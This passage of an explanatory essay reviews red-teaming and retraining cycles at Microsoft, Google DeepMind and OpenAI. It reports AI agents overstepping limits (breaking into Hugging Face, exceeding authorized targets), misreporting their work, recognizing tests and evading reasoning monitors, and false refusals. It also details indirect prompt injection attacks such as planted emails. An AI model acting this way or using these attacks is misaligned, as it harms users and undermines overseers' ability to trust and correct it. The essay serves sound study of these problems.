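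After several cycles, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This figure compares Phi-3 with and without safety training, so it reflects the public data as well as the red team's findings. Haider and colleagues believe that repeated cycles dealt with many more risks than a single round of training typically can, but they give no figures for a model trained only once. The prompts also came from the team whose reports had shaped the training data, so the test was close to a repeat of the attacks the models had been trained to resist.

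Other results in the same study look less impressive. The first two columns below come from *XSTest*. The last column comes from simulated conversations in which GPT-4 tried to get around the model's safety training. It includes every response with even the lowest level of harm.

| Model | Unsafe questions refused | Safe questions refused | Harmful responses in jailbreak conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
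| Phi-2 (Microsoft's earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% | 10.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% | 13.0% |

Phi-3 refused most unsafe questions, while Phi-2 refused almost none, but the two generations were only a few points apart under jailbreak attempts. Phi-3 also refused many safe questions. This was avoidable, since Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe questions than Phi-3-medium with about a fifth of the false refusals.

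In August 2024, Microsoft announced the Phi-3.5 models, which support more languages. Fluent speakers attacked one of them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. In all four languages, it usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but role-playing over several turns worked, so the weakness came from long conversations much more than from translation. The red team did not test less common languages extensively.

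Microsoft's red team later drew on its work with more than 100 products in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well current red-teaming works, and argues that testers should imitate real attacks on complete systems rather than only benchmark the model. The difference matters most when a model has access to other people's documents and can act on them.

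### Gemini and instructions hidden in email

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, rather than prompting the model directly. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize their latest email, which contains an instruction to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem, because forwarding information is an ordinary task for an assistant.

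*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0, used the results to train Gemini 2.5, and then attacked Gemini 2.5. The attacker had to write a single text that worked across many invented conversations, without knowing the private information in any of them. An attack succeeded only if the model carried out the action that sent the private information. The paper's attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which the attacker's best text worked.

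The researchers used three main automated attacks. TAP, which also appears in *HarmBench*, and Actor Critic produce readable text, while Beam Search adds strings of random-looking characters. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of the three succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario, and a highly successful text could cost less than $10 to produce.

To build training data, the team generated thousands of successful attacks and placed them in varied conversations. To get a good response to each, the researchers added a warning against revealing private information, had the model answer again, and kept the answers in which it ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. Because the model wrote these answers itself, they stayed close to its usual output, which reduces the risk of damaging its other abilities. The training also included reinforcement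 learning.

The attacks in the table below adapted to each model. The researchers had included email tools in the training data but kept the calendar tool out.

| Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

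Shi and colleagues summarize this as an average reduction of about 47%. That figure is in percentage points, as the mean success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Much of the drop comes from Beam Search, which produces odd strings that almost always failed against the new model. For the two attacks that write readable text, the mean fell only from 91% to 62%. A real attacker would use whichever method works best, and on the calendar tool the best method still worked 95% of the time.

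The protection extended beyond the tools used in training, but unevenly. TAP's success rate fell by nearly half on email but hardly at all on the calendar, while Actor Critic's fell more on the calendar than on email. The better model, Gemini 2.5, did not always take more queries to attack. Finding the best TAP text for the calendar took 2,160 queries against Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

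The researchers had first run a test much like a replay test. They collected 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0, covering five tools absent from the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The 18% and the 42% are not strictly comparable because the two tests used different mixes of scenarios, but TAP's near-total success on the calendar leaves little doubt that the first test made the new model look more robust than it is.

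It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. DeepMind had been running its attacks on successive versions since early 2024 and found that resistance to injection did not improve as much as general capability. Versions that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, since they also followed the attacker's instructions better. The researchers suspect that better instruction-following limited the gains against readable attacks. If they are right, the training helped more than the table shows.

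DeepMind used the same attack methods for training and testing, so the results cannot show how Gemini 2.5 would perform against an unfamiliar one. *CHASE* later found that training against a single attack method gave little protection against others, though DeepMind had used several.

In one case, a simple defence outside the model worked better than retraining. After the retrieved material, Shi and colleagues added a warning telling the model not to reveal private information. Adaptive TAP attacks on the calendar then succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, and 6.2% of the time when the warning was combined with the retrained model. But the warning would interfere when a user wants the assistant to share private information with someone they trust. The researchers also suspect that it works well partly because their attacks needed only one extra action from the model, and that it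 might fail against attacks that need more.

Retraining seems to have done little harm to general usefulness. DeepMind included the adversarial data in Gemini 2.5 Flash's regular training, and the model still matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. However, such a leaderboard might not reveal a false refusal here, which would be a new reluctance to act on legitimate instructions in a document.

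### OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a browser in which OpenAI's model can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf, so the model is exposed to untrusted text on almost every page. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a red-teaming loop that continues after release.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Before settling on an attack, the model can test a draft in a simulator, which returns everything the browser agent would do in response, along with the agent's private reasoning. The model can then revise and retest the draft several times. Outside attackers cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's model should find some weaknesses before they do.

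Some of the attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks on agents had aimed to elicit a particular phrase or a single unwanted action. In one demonstration, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive.

When OpenAI's attacker finds a new class of attack, the company trains an updated agent, giving priority to the attacks that the current agent fails to resist. A loop of this kind produced the checkpoint that OpenAI had sent to all Atlas users by December 2025. OpenAI also changes its monitoring and the instructions around the model in response to the attacks. Because Atlas is already in use, the company can imitate tactics it sees real attackers use and feed them into the loop, which makes the agent less likely to learn to resist only OpenAI's own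 attacker.

OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. This is some evidence that the loop discovers new weaknesses. There is much less evidence that the repairs work, since OpenAI gives no attack success rate for the agent before or after retraining. The company does not expect the work to end, and says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

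### When a newer version is worse

Safety can get worse from one model version to the next, even at a company with extensive red-teaming. In 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks.

OpenAI had been adding protections against hostile users with each launch. Automated red-teaming had found universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work for many different requests. In response, OpenAI strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, separate systems that detect dangerous use. For the next version, GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it found that the model gave safer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, and refused fewer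 harmless requests.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would exceed the user's instructions by going beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

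How much a result of zero failures shows depends on the number of trials. If a hypothetical test had 100 independent trials and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. More importantly, the trials cover only one kind of situation. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifying which alignment tests it had built after training and how the test with planted bait related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also added that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

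OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the model could complete harder tasks without help than its predecessors could. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed by being less honest about which actions it had taken and by continuing with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, in the words quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

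This is the same decision that automated loops make when they reject an update, but it involved a finished commercial product. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was visible without an attack. A model that misreports its work during an ordinary task can harm a user who isn't trying to misuse it, and a programme that only counts successful attacks would not measure this. OpenAI chose to work on the safety of future models instead of repairing this one for release.

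### Three weeks before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, received access to OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on October 26, 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17.

The most important finding in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was that an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when the biological classifiers, an outer layer of protection, were switched off. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved this way. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided a variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused every request from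 the start.

Testing with the classifiers off revealed that, after the change, one of the system's two layers of protection had nearly stopped working on this task. The complete system scored perfectly both before and after the change, so a developer that tested only the final product would have missed the fault.

The repair is less certain than the move from rare refusals to complete refusal suggests, because SecureBio measured it on the same test that had revealed the fault. SecureBio also describes the variants as different safeguard configurations of the same underlying checkpoint, so the change may not have involved a new round of training. A developer can respond this way within days, when retraining a large model would take too long.

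The system card describes a similar but wider problem. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had adjusted both models' "refusal boundaries" for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks regressed. Mowshowitz adds that this only partly mitigated the problem. As with the threshold of the 2019 offensive-language filter, moving a boundary may only replace successful attacks with false refusals. The number of legitimate requests the models began to refuse would show whether that happened here.

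On most alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, though they more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. These results are hard to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested.

### When a model recognizes the test

Testers hope that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. This need not be true if the model can tell the difference. Let r be the share of test cases that it recognizes as tests. The measured rate of violations is then

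r × (violation rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − r) × (violation rate when it does not)

Suppose a hypothetical model never violates its guidelines when it recognizes a test, but violates them 20% of the time otherwise. An early checkpoint that recognizes 10% of the tests will have a measured violation rate of 18%. A later one that recognizes 70% will have a measured rate of 6%. The measured rate has fallen by two-thirds, but users would encounter violations as often as before.

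Repeated rounds could make this worse. Each round trains the model to behave well in situations that testers have constructed, and these may share small oddities, such as an unusually tempting shortcut or an implausibly tidy inbox. A model could learn to behave well when it notices these oddities. Daniel Ziegler suspected a simpler version of this problem in Redwood Research's injury filter, although that filter could not recognize that it was being tested.

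The danger is more serious for some tests than for others. A jailbreak sent by a red teamer looks much like one sent by a criminal, so a model that refuses because the message seems to be an attack will often refuse in both cases. Tests of honesty and of staying within instructions are more vulnerable because they imitate ordinary work, and a model that can tell them from real work might behave well only during the tests.

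Evaluators had already met this difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported at the model's launch that it mentioned being evaluated much more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. For this reason, the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that the rarity of bad behaviour in its tests was only weak evidence either way about whether the model was aligned. Counting these mentions probably underestimates how often the model recognized a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it, and GPT-6 Astra wrote out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did.

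GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it has recognized a test, so if this becomes less reliable, testers will find it harder to estimate r. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores from a model that is more aware of being tested mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

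His inference is reasonable but goes further than the evidence. A model may recognize a test and act as it would have otherwise, in which case r makes no difference. Equal scores are compatible with a safer model, an unchanged one or a worse one. Testers could learn more by giving a model pairs of tasks that differ only in how artificial they look, or by building tests from real use. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes one attempt to build a test from real use, a simulation based on OpenAI's internal traffic with Codex, its coding agent. Such tests should be harder to recognize, though a capable model might still recognize them.

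### Final scores and missing rounds

None of the three developers' accounts of repeated attack and retraining includes a success rate for every round. Haider and colleagues give one overall reduction for Phi-3 and a chart of harmful responses before and after safety training. OpenAI gives no rates for its browser agent, and the headline results for GPT-6 Astra compare it with the previous released model. Meta had published only slightly more for Llama 2, giving the first and last values of γ, its measure of successful attacks per hour. *CHASE*, however, reports results for every iteration.

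DeepMind's account of Gemini is the most informative from a large developer, though it covers only two versions. Shi and colleagues give separate results for each attack and tool, publish the old attacks' misleading success rate beside those of the adaptive attacks, and include the case in which their training barely helped.

A final score can also understate a model's risk if the developer used that score to choose the model. Microsoft used the same safety benchmarks to compare candidates and to report the finished models' results. Suppose a developer tests five candidates, each with a true violation rate of 10%, using 200 different attacks on each. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest will on average be about 7.5%. If the developer releases that candidate and publishes its score, the published rate will be about a quarter below the true rate, even though the model is no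 safer than the others. Publishing all five results or testing the chosen candidate with new attacks would reveal this.
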